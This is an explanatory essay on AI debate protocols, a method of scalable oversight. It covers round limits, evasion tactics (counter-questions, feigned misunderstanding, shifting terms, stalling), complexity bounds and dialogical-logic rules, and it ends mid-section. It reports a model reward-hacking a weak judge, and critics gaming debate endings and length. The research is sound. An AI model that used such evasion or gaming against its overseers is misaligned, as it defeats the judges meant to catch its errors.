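# Round limits and evasive answers in AI debate protocols

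## What an AI debate is and how a debater avoids answering

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers the supervisors cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge picks the winner. Developers can use the verdict as a training signal, to make the winner's way of arguing more common, or as a check on an answer before anyone relies on it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and later researchers have mostly kept the basic game and changed its rules.

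Judges get tired and computation costs money, so designers set a round limit, which is the maximum number of rounds before the judge must decide. A round is one exchange in which each debater takes a turn. Under a limit, a debater with a weak case can dodge questions, repeat itself or shift what its words mean until the rounds run out, instead of arguing. Designers therefore have to consider dodging when they choose the limit.

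### Why a weaker judge needs help

People train current models partly by rating their outputs, which works as long as the rater can tell a good output from a bad one. Irving and colleagues describe tasks of increasing difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks for the model to imitate. They cannot do others, such as a robot's backflip, but can still judge the result. On harder tasks, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to see, and a second system that points out flaws would help. But that system may allege a flaw that isn't real, so somebody has to point out what is wrong with the allegation, and so on. In a debate, two agents continue this process, attacking each other's statements until the remaining dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

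In *Writeup*, their account of OpenAI's experiments with human debaters, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues argue that paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson encourages lazy and wrong answers. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues expect the same problem with AI systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks, so they want an equally capable system to find the faults in the answers.

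The problem already shows up in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the only judge. The judge's scores went up while the share of correct answers went down, because the model was exploiting the judge's errors. When the researchers added an opponent that criticised each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

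### The 2018 game

The simplest version of the game has five steps.

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

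The judge's instructions can be as loose as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". After training, developers can stop after the second step and take the answer, because training has already rewarded answers that stand up to attack.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday, where the traveller is the judge. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The traveller might have felt sure after the second statement and again after the third, and been wrong both times. The debate should therefore end when one side resigns because it no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels ready to decide.

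If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of raising the passport, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. A debate follows a single line of argument, and leaving that line amounts to conceding. This keeps debates short even when the full case for an answer would branch into thousands of considerations. (In an idealised mathematical version of the game, more rounds let the same judge settle harder questions.) This rule against changing the subject depends on the judge noticing when a debater does so.

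The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They present it as an empirical claim that could hold in one setting and fail in another. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that the claim fails if the best way to win is to trick the judge, confuse the judge, or prolong the debate indefinitely. Evasion belongs on that list because a lie that nobody can refute before the turns run out helps a debater as much as one that nobody can refute at all.

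### What the next question does to a liar

Irving and colleagues' best illustration of refutation is a game about a hidden photograph of a cat, which two debaters can see but the judge cannot. The debaters may talk, draw rectangles on a blank copy for the judge, and reveal one pixel each during the game. Alice, the honest debater, says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob claims the photograph shows a dog and cannot admit that the green is a cat's eye, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice draws a thin rectangle and points out that a blade of grass would show green at the rectangle's top or bottom. Bob now has to invent a second explanation that fits the first, and then a third. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals.

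Each reply Bob gives is a commitment, a statement that Alice can hold him to later. Each commitment limits what he can say next, until he either asserts something the judge can check or contradicts himself. Alice seldom needs to reveal her pixel, because if she states a pixel's colour and Bob does not use his own reveal to prove her wrong, he has effectively conceded that she is right. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult when they played the game, but they ran no formal experiment.

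Bob lies, but he answers every question. If he had instead asked what Alice meant by "centre", or complained that she was ignoring the dog's ears, she would have used a turn without getting him to commit to anything.

A round limit makes an evasive reply more useful to a liar. The other debater can press a question only while turns remain, and nobody can question what a debater says in the last turn. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, and both wrote at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. A question asked in the first turn therefore gets its reply in the second. If that reply is evasive, the honest debater can complain in the third turn, but the debate then ends, so a single evasion is enough to avoid answering.

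Irving and colleagues saw that delay could matter, but they treated it as a legitimate way to argue. In their example, a debate may last 100 moves, and Alice may argue that the question cannot be settled in that time. She proves this by holding out, and Bob proves her wrong if he wins within 100 moves. This is a fair test in a board game, where every move changes the position. In ordinary language, a debater can take a turn without advancing the debate, so holding out may prove nothing about the question. A known ending can also distort how debaters attack. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a forum post of May 2026, reports that critic models in one training set-up learned to save their most valuable criticism for the final turn, when no reply could follow.

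### The free-text debates of 2019

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues tested the game with human debaters and judges. One debater defended the correct answer and stayed honest throughout, and the other defended a clearly worse answer. At first, the two alternated free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to show the transcripts to crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The team worried that these workers rushed, so it switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters. But even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably find the right answer. The team eventually aimed for more than 90% correct verdicts with at most ten minutes of the judge's time, and became convinced that free text would not meet that target.

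The main problem was evasion. Dishonest debaters could get away with ignoring a question, or a request to focus on one part of the argument, because the judge lost track of which objections had been answered. They also pretended to misunderstand questions, or said that a question was too poorly specified to answer. Many debates turned into two people each repeating slightly different versions of their most compelling point.

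The exchange that Barnes and colleagues reproduce comes from a puzzle about icebergs in a bath. They took their questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, and neorich, a poster on Physics Forums, describes what looks like the original. Three baths are full to the brim, and each has an iceberg floating in it: one with an air bubble inside, one with a pocket of unfrozen water, and one with a railway spike. When the icebergs melt, the first two baths stay full to the brim and the level in the third falls. Physics Van's *Floating Ice*, a University of Illinois answer page, explains the case of plain ice using Archimedes' principle. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and melting does not change the weight of the ice, so the meltwater exactly fills the space that the ice took up below the waterline. The spike lowers the level because it sinks once the ice is gone, and then displaces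 only its own volume of water.

After securing a point of agreement, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same after melting if the ice had frozen unevenly, with any variation in density from place to place. The right answer is yes, since only the total weight matters. But the dishonest debater seems to have been defending the view that the air berg and the water berg behave differently. An air bubble is an extreme case of uneven density, so answering yes would have nearly conceded the puzzle. Answering no would have been a definite false statement, which the honest debater could have challenged in the next turn.

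The dishonest debater said neither, and instead asked what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density stayed constant. They then asked why the honest debater gave the same answer for A and W (presumably the air and water bergs) when their densities differ.

The clarification requested makes no difference to the result, because ice that is denser overall floats lower and the bath stays full either way. The counter-question is cleverer because it assumes that density matters, which is what the honest debater had been asking about, and leaves the honest debater to explain why. If the 350-character cap still applied, the honest debater's next turn had to explain uneven density, answer the new question and repeat the old one. Barnes and colleagues read the whole reply as an attempt to stall and take control of the debate. But a judge who didn't know the physics could hardly have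 held it against the debater who gave it, since questions about density sometimes do hide a catch, as the railway spike shows, and careful people do ask what a term means.

Beth Barnes thought the trouble was more fundamental than judges not reading closely enough, an explanation Filan (2021) raised in a podcast interview with Barnes. When two physicists each claim there is a flaw in the other's argument, a listener who does not understand the problem they are discussing cannot know which claim to pursue, however good the listener's comprehension. The debaters do know, and the team's later rules, which include putting questions to an earlier copy of the opponent, are meant to use that knowledge.

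This evidence is thin in some ways, since Barnes and colleagues give no win rates for the free-text debates, the questions were a small set of physics puzzles, and the debaters were people. But Barnes and colleagues were looking for ways to break the game, and a few successful dodges are enough for that, because a system trained to win has a strong incentive to find them too.

### Kinds of evasion

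Evasion, then, is a reply that takes up a turn without settling the question asked. The cases from 2019, with some that Barnes described to Filan, come in seven kinds:

- ignoring the question and carrying on with one's own case;
- feigning misunderstanding, or calling the question too vague to answer;
- answering with a counter-question;
- alleging a flaw in the opponent's argument when asked about one's own;
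- repeating one's strongest point in new words;
- shifting the meaning of a term to suit the current challenge;
- giving a non-committal answer, for example that a claim is wrongly framed and neither true nor false.

A shift of meaning is the hardest evasion to spot because each reply looks like a proper answer. In another iceberg debate, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the bath overflows. They used "the iceberg" to mean the remaining ice, which does sink, when challenged on the sinking, but the ice and the air together when challenged on the overflow.

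Repetition is also the most common form of stalling, in which a debater repeats moves to use up turns or keep a debate from ending. The 45-word density reply used two of the seven kinds of evasion, feigned misunderstanding and a counter-question. Nearly all seven resemble something an honest debater might do, such as misunderstanding a question or objecting to one that really is badly framed.

### Consultancy

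To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI or human expert argues to the judge unopposed. Michael and colleagues introduced the comparison. Their judges answered questions about a story they could not read, while a consultant who had read it argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The researchers meant consultancy to represent a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, in which one unreliable expert talks to a person who cannot check its claims.

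With human experts, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Evasion explains a good part of the gap. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Nobody else in the conversation knew what the consultant was leaving out, so the judge had to extract it alone. Having an opponent does not eliminate the problem, since in 21% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to respond to the other side's points.

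Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy with GPT-4 arguing, but GPT-4 was bad at lying. Carro and colleagues used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant.

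Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that anyone who asks a chatbot a hard question and then tries to check the answer by asking more is also in a consultancy. In their protocol, the user accepts a claim only after enough checks have passed, and rejects it by default if the allowed rounds run out first. A model therefore gains nothing by stalling, but a true claim is also rejected if checking it takes too long.

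### The choices a designer has to make

A protocol designer first sets the number of rounds, based on how far a dispute must narrow before the judge can settle it. Protocols that narrow the debate repeatedly also need a depth limit, the maximum number of times a debate may move to a sub-claim of the previous round. The designer then needs rules on repetition, because a generous limit does little for the honest side if the other side can fill the rounds by repeating one move. The designer must also define what counts as an answer and what happens when a reply is not one. These rules catch a flat refusal more easily than a shift of meaning, so the protocol also needs a way to hold a debater to what it meant earlier, such as questions to a past copy of that debater.

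Penalties for evasion will sometimes fall on an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. The rules have to distinguish that debater from one who is evading. The designer also chooses how to score verdicts and who may end the debate. It makes sense to set a round limit only after these choices, starting with debaters that have not been trained against the judge. Training to win changes how debaters behave, so the limits need resetting once it starts. For instance, Kenton and colleagues' critic wrote longer and longer responses and won almost every time until they capped its word count. The last step is to determine how much of the pressure that open-ended questioning puts on a liar remains under all these limits.

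## Working out how many rounds a question needs

The number of rounds a question needs depends on how far the dispute has to narrow and how much the debaters may write in one turn. Complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or communication a problem takes, gives exact answers for ideal debaters and judges. A designer can start from those numbers and correct them for real debaters and judges.

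### One path through the tree

All the possible debates on a question form a tree, in which each opening statement is a branch and each reply to it is a smaller branch. The reason an answer is right may lie in the whole tree, which no judge could read, while a debate follows only one path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where the best opening move depends on every possible continuation. A single game between strong players is still good evidence about the best opening move, because each player looks for the continuation that is worst for the other.

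Lines of argument that nobody pursues still affect a debate's outcome, because either debater could have pursued them. Suppose Alice opens with an argument that has six weak points. Bob needs to attack only the weakest, and if Alice withstands that attack, the judge can infer that attacking the other five would also have failed. This inference is unsound if Bob cannot find the weakest point or if Alice can change her position after seeing where he attacks.

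Irving and colleagues measured the effect of changing position in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that had learned to recognise a digit from a few visible pixels. Two search programs saw the whole image, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing one genuine pixel each. The judge picked the right digit this often:

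| | 4 pixels (2 rounds) | 6 pixels (3 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar free to switch digits | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar names its digit in advance | 85.2% | 88.9% |

A third round added about 15 points when the liar could switch and fewer than 4 when it could not. Making the liar commit added about 25 points to the two-round game. A designer with few rounds should therefore probably first work on making the liar commit. However, these gains come from a game with a program for a judge and evidence that nobody could fake, and they may be quite different for arguments in words.

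A debater can shorten a long argument even when each step depends on the one before. The debater states what the first half establishes, and the opponent chooses which half to dispute. Repeating this narrows a chain of 1,024 steps to a single step in ten choices. The number of rounds then depends on the deepest line of argument that affects the answer, and much longer lines can exist without affecting it. For example, professional Go games very rarely pass 400 moves, although Tromp and Farnebäck constructed artificial games that last more than 10^47 moves.

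### What each extra turn can buy

Irving and colleagues made the picture of the tree exact by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, then worked out which yes-or-no questions such a judge gets right after a given number of turns. In the table, Alice argues for yes and Bob for no, and two turns make one round.

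| Turns | Complexity class | Which questions the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | P | Those the judge can answer alone |
| 1 | NP | Those where a yes has a proof the judge can check, such as a completed sudoku grid |
| 2 | Σ₂P, level 2 of the polynomial hierarchy | Those where a yes means that some proposal of Alice's survives every objection of Bob's |
| A fixed number n | ΣₙP, level n of the polynomial hierarchy | The same, with n alternating layers of proposal, objection and reply |
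| A number that grows polynomially with the question | PSPACE | Anything a computer can work out in a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |

Each row includes all the questions in the rows above it. The one-turn row corresponds to ordinary reinforcement learning, where a model produces something and a person checks it. PSPACE is a very large class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and the outcome of simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps. The link between PSPACE and long games is much older than AI debate. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, credit it to a 1981 paper by Chandra and colleagues.

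A protocol that allows six turns on every question, whatever its length, stays at level 6 of the polynomial hierarchy. If the hierarchy does not collapse, this limit excludes questions that more turns could settle. If two neighbouring levels contained the same questions, every higher level would contain only those questions too, and raising the fixed limit past that point would add none. The hierarchy would also collapse if some fixed number of turns were enough for all of PSPACE, so if it doesn't collapse, no fixed limit reaches PSPACE. Complexity theorists commonly assume that it doesn't, and *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games* calls the assumption reasonable, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has even proved that PSPACE contains questions the judge could not answer alone.

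The classes describe how the number of turns needed grows with the length of the question, but not how many turns a particular question needs. Working through a case helps with that.

### Counting the primes below 2^20

Irving and colleagues use prime counting as an example of a question too big for its judge. There are 82,025 primes below 2^20 (1,048,576). The judge can subtract and can test whether one number is prime, but cannot test a million numbers.

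Suppose Alice is the dishonest debater and says there are 82,026. The debate then goes like this:

1. Alice must also state how many primes lie below the midpoint, 524,288. The true count is 43,390, which leaves 38,635 in the upper half. Her two halves have to add up to her total, so she must be wrong about at least one of them.
2. Bob names a half that she has wrong.
3. Alice states the count up to the midpoint of that half, and Bob again names a part that she has wrong.
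4. After twenty such rounds a single number remains, and Alice is committed to a falsehood about it, for example that 1,048,575 is prime. The judge tests that number and Bob wins.

If Alice had told the truth throughout, every part Bob could name would have been correct, and he would have lost on the last number.

A designer who finds twenty rounds too many can stop early. After ten rounds, the range still contains 1,024 numbers, and Alice asserts a count for it that Bob denies. The judge must then guess or check all 1,024 numbers unaided, which takes 1,023 more tests than after twenty rounds.

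Splitting the range more finely also saves rounds. Alice can state the running count at 31 points that divide the range into 32 equal parts, and Bob can name one of the 32. Since 32^4 is 2^20, four challenges narrow the range to a single number. This time the debaters do the extra work. Alice writes 124 counts instead of 20, and Bob has to look for the error among 32 parts on each turn. The judge has very little to do, since only the running counts at the two ends of the part Bob names matter.

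| Way of splitting | Rounds | Counts Alice writes after her total | Numbers left for the judge to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| In halves, to the end | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| In halves, stopping at ten rounds | 10 | 10 | 1,024 |
| In 32 parts | 4 | 124 | 1 |
| In 1,024 parts | 2 | 2,046 | 1 |
| In 1,048,576 parts | 1 | 1,048,575 | 1 |

In general, if a question breaks into N pieces, each round divides what is left into b parts, and the judge can check m pieces unaided, the debate needs log(N/m) / log(b) rounds, rounded up. If the judge can check 32 numbers, the halving debate needs only fifteen rounds and the 32-way debate only three. The number of rounds grows slowly with the size of the question. A range a thousand times longer adds only ten halvings.

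The formula assumes that every round narrows the dispute, but an evasive debater can prevent a round from doing so. If Alice wastes one of the twenty rounds in the halving debate, the judge is left with two numbers instead of one, which is little extra work, but wasting one of the four rounds in the 32-way debate leaves 32. A wasted round multiplies the judge's remaining work by the number of parts in a split, so the protocols that save the most rounds are hurt most by each evasion. They need either spare rounds or a stricter rule about non-answers.

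Statistical questions behave like the prime count. Irving and colleagues note that even a debate about the mean of a large data set has to narrow through smaller and smaller subsets until it reaches one entry. The debaters also need to name each subset in a way the judge understands, which is easy for ranges of numbers and harder for, say, trial patients with mild symptoms.

### How little the judge has to read

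The protocol in the last row of the table, with one round and a million counts, is less absurd for human judges if they read only the part of the transcript that the debaters disagree about. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a judge must read. It defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, from the question and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict whenever the honest debater plays correctly. The judge may choose each bit based on the bits already inspected, and the transcript can be as long as the debaters like.

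Their main tool is the single-step challenge, in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to one wrong step. They describe the computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice now defends the answer 0, and the challenge works as follows:

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob either accepts her values or names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the final gate, which contradicts her own answer, he can name that gate instead.
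3. The judge reads the name of the gate, then Alice's values for the gate and its two inputs, and checks them against the gate's rule.

If the true answer is 1, Alice must break a rule at some gate to reach 0, and Bob can point to that gate. If the true answer is 0 and she has filled in the circuit correctly, Bob has no broken rule to point to. Naming one gate takes log₂(circuit size) bits and the three values take one bit each, so the judge reads at most log₂(circuit size) + 3 bits. For a circuit of 2^20 gates, that is 23 bits.

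The debaters could instead walk down the circuit one gate at a time, as they did through the prime numbers, until they reach a bit of the question itself. The judge then reads one bit for each level of the circuit and one more at the bottom. For a circuit with 2^20 gates in 1,024 levels, the judge reads 1,025 bits if the debaters walk and 23 if they use the single-step challenge. If the same number of gates forms a tree only 20 levels deep, walking takes 21 bits, and Alice doesn't have to write out a million values. So the single-step challenge is better for a long chain of dependent steps, and walking is better for a broad, shallow argument.

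The single-step challenge also works on the judge's own reasoning. After an ordinary debate, Alice can write out each step by which the judge would reach a verdict from the transcript, and Bob can point to a wrong step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this method to prove that the questions debate can decide with a judge who reads only a logarithmic number of bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a limited hint that depends only on the question's length. Debate can therefore decide the same questions with this judge as with any efficient judge.

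A judge needs at least log(n) bits if every one of the question's n bits can affect the answer. For a million-bit question, that minimum is 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 queries are enough however complex the problem, but their upper bound depends on the size of the circuit that does the judge's checking, and so on the problem. If the circuit's size is the square of the question's length, the bound is about 43 bits, which is still tiny.

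(The researchers call their method cross-examination. Barnes and colleagues used the same word in 2020 for past-copy questioning, a different rule which in theory extends debate to the still larger class NEXP.)

### Deleting rounds that nobody reads

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if a judge can decide a question by reading l bits, some valid debate on it has at most 2^l rounds, with each debater writing one bit per round.

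The proof starts by counting the places where the judge could look. The first place is fixed. The second depends on whether the first bit was 0 or 1, so there are two candidates, then four for the third, and so on. If the judge reads l bits, there are fewer than 2^l candidates in total. If a debate has more rounds than candidates, at least one round contains none of them, so the judge would never read it.

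Later moves may depend on what the debaters said in that round, so the honest debater imagines it after it is deleted. She works out the move she would have made, supposes that her opponent answered 0, and continues from there. Her strategy wins against every possible reply, including the imagined one, and the judge never looks at the deleted round, so deleting it should be harmless. The debaters can keep deleting rounds this way until every remaining round has at least one bit that the judge might read.

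The ceiling is loose in practice. A judge who reads 10 bits never needs more than 1,024 rounds, and one who reads 23 bits never needs more than about 8.4 million. The single-step challenge on 2^20 gates takes a little over a million one-bit rounds, which is within the 23-bit ceiling. If a round is instead one turn by each debater, the same challenge takes a single round, with a very long turn by Alice and a short one by Bob. A round limit therefore means little unless the protocol also limits the length of a turn.

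The deletion trick also assumes that a debater learns nothing from the other side's replies. A real honest debater may ask a question because she doesn't yet know where her opponent's argument fails, and the reply may help her find out even if the judge skips it. So when the debaters are people or language models, a round that the judge ignores can still be worth keeping.

### Judges who flip coins or ask in private

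Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* that a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits of the debate, using a logarithmic number of coin flips to choose which bits to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that coin flips hardly help, but the two results are compatible. Condon and colleagues count only the bits the judge reads from the debate, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues also count the bits read from the question.

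Random spot checks require extra turns because a losing player can stall. In the 1995 construction, the two players build a path together, which takes n turns if both are honest, but a player who expects to lose can refuse to extend it. Condon and colleagues therefore let the debate run for g turns, with g greater than 4n, and have the judge compare a randomly chosen earlier turn with the last ones. A player who never lets the path finish can look cooperative at no more than n − 1 of the points where the judge might check, so the chance of escaping detection is at most 2(n − 1)/(g − 3). If honest play takes 20 turns, a staller can escape up to 49% of the time in an 81-turn debate, and reducing that to 5% with a single check takes 763 turns. Checking several random points in the same transcript takes far fewer turns.

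Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, considers a judge that has only a fixed amount of memory and may miss a lie, after which the debate could go on forever. Gezer counts a debate that never ends as an error by the judge, and therefore lets the honest debater concede any round in which the opponent has lied undetected. The judge can then start a new round and have another chance to catch the lie.

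*Making Games Short* (Feige and Kilian, 1997) studies games in which the referee questions the two players privately. Gutoski's *Short Quantum Games* (2005) summarises the results. A referee who sends one private message to each player, gets one private reply from each and then decides can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE. With many such exchanges, the referee can settle everything in EXP, the class of questions that a computer can answer in exponential time. *Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games* (2020) counts Feige and Kilian's single round as two turns, one for the questions and one for the replies. Two public turns reach only level 2 of the polynomial hierarchy, so privacy gives the referee much of the power that would otherwise take extra rounds. A player who cannot see the other side's question or reply has a harder time adjusting a story to fit them.

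Private questioning is attractive for a protocol with few rounds, but Feige and Kilian's theorem does not show what questions to ask. Their method turns logic into algebra, and that step has no obvious counterpart in an ordinary-language dispute. Their result also left open the power of such games with a fixed number of three or more turns, which was still unresolved in 2010 according to *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*.

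### Where people and language models differ from the theory

All of these results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls too strong an assumption. In each round of the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted. If he can't count primes any faster than the judge can, he has to pick a half at random. Alice can put her whole error on one number, which leaves Bob a one in 2^20 chance of reaching it. Splitting the range into 32 parts each round doesn't improve his odds, because four guesses at one in 32 also give one in 2^20.

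Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, work out when guessing is good enough. In their example, a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. A paper drawn at random from those she counts as supporting the claim will then be a misreported one at least a quarter of the time. If she had said that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misreported paper could be enough to overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50. In their protocol, Bob wins at once if he shows that an argument is this fragile.

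They write ρ for the fragility of an argument, which is 4 in the example with two thirds of the papers, and prove that a debate that narrows d times catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Bob therefore needs on the order of ρ^d repeated debates to be confident of catching the lie. With ρ at 4, a depth limit of four means roughly 256 debates and a depth limit of ten means roughly a million. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats the judge's opinions as a black box, which it can query but not look inside. When debaters cannot find the flaw, adding depth therefore requires many more debates than the number of rounds suggests, so it is better to use a few wide splits, with each claim resting on evidence that has some margin.

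The theory also assumes that the judge can follow a long debate without getting lost. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which a person can follow only three at a time. In theory such a judge is as powerful as any other, because the judge only needs to check each step against its neighbours, as an amateur can check that every move in a Go game is legal. They expect people to find this unnatural and perhaps to make more mistakes. The same problem arises with a proof thousands of pages long in mathematics the judge has never seen. The judge can follow the dispute down to one inference and check its form without understanding the words in it, but nobody knows how reliably people do this.

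The analysis also idealises the question. Counts of primes add up, so an error in the total must appear in one of the parts. Irving and colleagues are less sure that this holds for arguments that weigh several kinds of evidence. They also give a case where narrowing fails, a simulation with random noise. Alice can choose the noise so that every step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely, and a judge who checks one step will find nothing wrong.

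Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that debaters usually can't exploit the judge's structure when the judge is a large language model, although their proofs let debaters do so when it is a circuit. They leave open whether debates between real language models show the logarithmic scaling at all.

Perhaps the most important difference for a designer is that the formal games have no evasive answers. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice loses immediately if her answers to the sub-claims do not add up to the claim she is defending, and the judges in the other proofs also apply a fixed rule to whatever the debaters write. A judge of an ordinary conversation has no such rule. If Alice replies to a request for a count by asking what Bob means by "below", she uses up a round without narrowing the range.

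## Writing rules against stalling and repetition

If Alice can use up a round by asking what Bob means by "below", she can use up the next one by asking again. A round limit eventually stops her, but it may also stop Bob before he has asked all his questions. Logicians wrote several rules against stalling decades before AI debate, for games in which two players argue over a formula. For one of these rules, there is a proof that the player who should win still wins when the limit is very small.

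### Arguing over a formula

Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz developed dialogical logic, which explains words such as "and" and "not" by how people may attack and defend claims that contain them. One player, the Proponent, states a thesis, and the other, the Opponent, attacks it. They then take turns, and each turn, called a move, either attacks something the other player has said or answers an attack.

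| Claim | How to attack it | How to answer the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Ask for A, or ask for B | State the part the attacker asked for |
| A or B | Ask which one | State A or state B, as the defender prefers |
| If A then B | State A | State B |
| Not A | State A | No answer is possible, but the defender may attack A |

Both players attack and defend in the same way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic*, these forms follow how people use such claims in real arguments. Someone who says "A and B" has to be able to argue for both, so the attacker chooses which to ask for. Someone who says "A or B" only has to argue for one, so the defender chooses.

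The game also needs rules about facts and winning. The Proponent may make a simple statement, meaning one without logical words, only if the Opponent has already made it. This keeps him from winning by bringing in his own facts. A player with no legal move loses, so whoever moves last wins.

When the thesis is "if p then p", where p is any simple statement, the Opponent attacks it by stating p. The Proponent may then state p himself, because she has just done so, and that answers her attack. She has nothing left to attack, so he wins.

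Winning one such game doesn't prove a thesis. The Proponent can win with "p and (if p then p)" if the Opponent carelessly asks for the second half. If she asks for p instead, he can't state it, and he loses. Logicians therefore call a thesis valid only if the Proponent has a winning strategy, a plan that wins whatever the Opponent does. An AI debate is more like a single game, so its verdict depends on how well the players play.

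### Who wins a game that never ends

The rules so far let a player repeat a move. In the game about "if p then p", the Opponent can attack the thesis a second time by stating p again. If she keeps attacking and the Proponent keeps answering, the game never ends. If the rules award endless games to the Opponent, she wins even though nobody can refute the thesis.

Awarding endless games to the Proponent is no better. Suppose his thesis is "if p and q, then r", which is not valid. The Opponent states "p and q", and he cannot reply with r because she has not stated it. But he can win by asking her for p endlessly. Calling endless games a draw would still help whichever player was about to lose.

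Clerbout (2013), in *Étude sur quelques sémantiques dialogiques*, observes that exact repetition cannot, in principle, change the result and only gains time unfairly. Clerbout also wants every game to be finite because the games are supposed to explain meaning through the practice of argument, and no real argument goes on forever. Lorenz had already required this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022), Lorenz defined a proposition as something with an associated game in which each play ends in a win or a loss after finitely many moves.

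### Banning exact repetition

The older remedy forbids a player from making the same move twice in response to the same earlier move. This is enough to end every game whose thesis contains only "and", "or", "if" and "not", because each claim in such a game allows only a few different attacks and answers.

A ban on repeating moves doesn't guarantee a finite game once the thesis contains "every" or "some". The defender of "something is both red and not red" has to name an example, and can name one object after another without repeating a move. Some logicians have tried to fix this by counting near-repetitions as repetitions. Clerbout objects that this approach needs a new definition for each kind of logic, and knows of no version for "every" and "some" that guarantees a finite game.

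A ban on identical wording has the same gap in any debate held in ordinary language, because a speaker can always reword a claim. It would have caught none of the reworded points in the free-text debates of 2019.

The ban also forbids some repetitions that a player needs. Clerbout's example is the thesis "not not (p or not p)", which is valid even in intuitionistic logic, a stricter logic in which a claim is true only if there is a proof of it. In games for this logic, a player may answer only the most recent unanswered attack.

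1. The Opponent attacks the thesis by stating "not (p or not p)".
2. The Proponent attacks that by stating "p or not p".
3. She asks which.
4. He may not state p, because she hasn't, so he says "not p".
5. She attacks that by stating p.
6. He would now like to change his answer to p, but her question in step 3 is no longer the most recent unanswered attack. He repeats step 2 word for word.
7. She asks which, as before.
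8. He says p, which she stated in step 5, and she has no move left.

The Proponent wins by repeating his attack, because the Opponent made an admission between the two attacks. The traditional rule for these games therefore has an exception that lets the Proponent repeat an attack once the Opponent has made a new simple statement. Its defenders say that the situation has changed, so the second attack is not a repetition. Clerbout finds this unconvincing, since the same could be said in classical games, where the traditional rule allows no exception. For a debate protocol, though, the exception is a sensible test of whether a repetition is legitimate.

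### Restricting the Opponent

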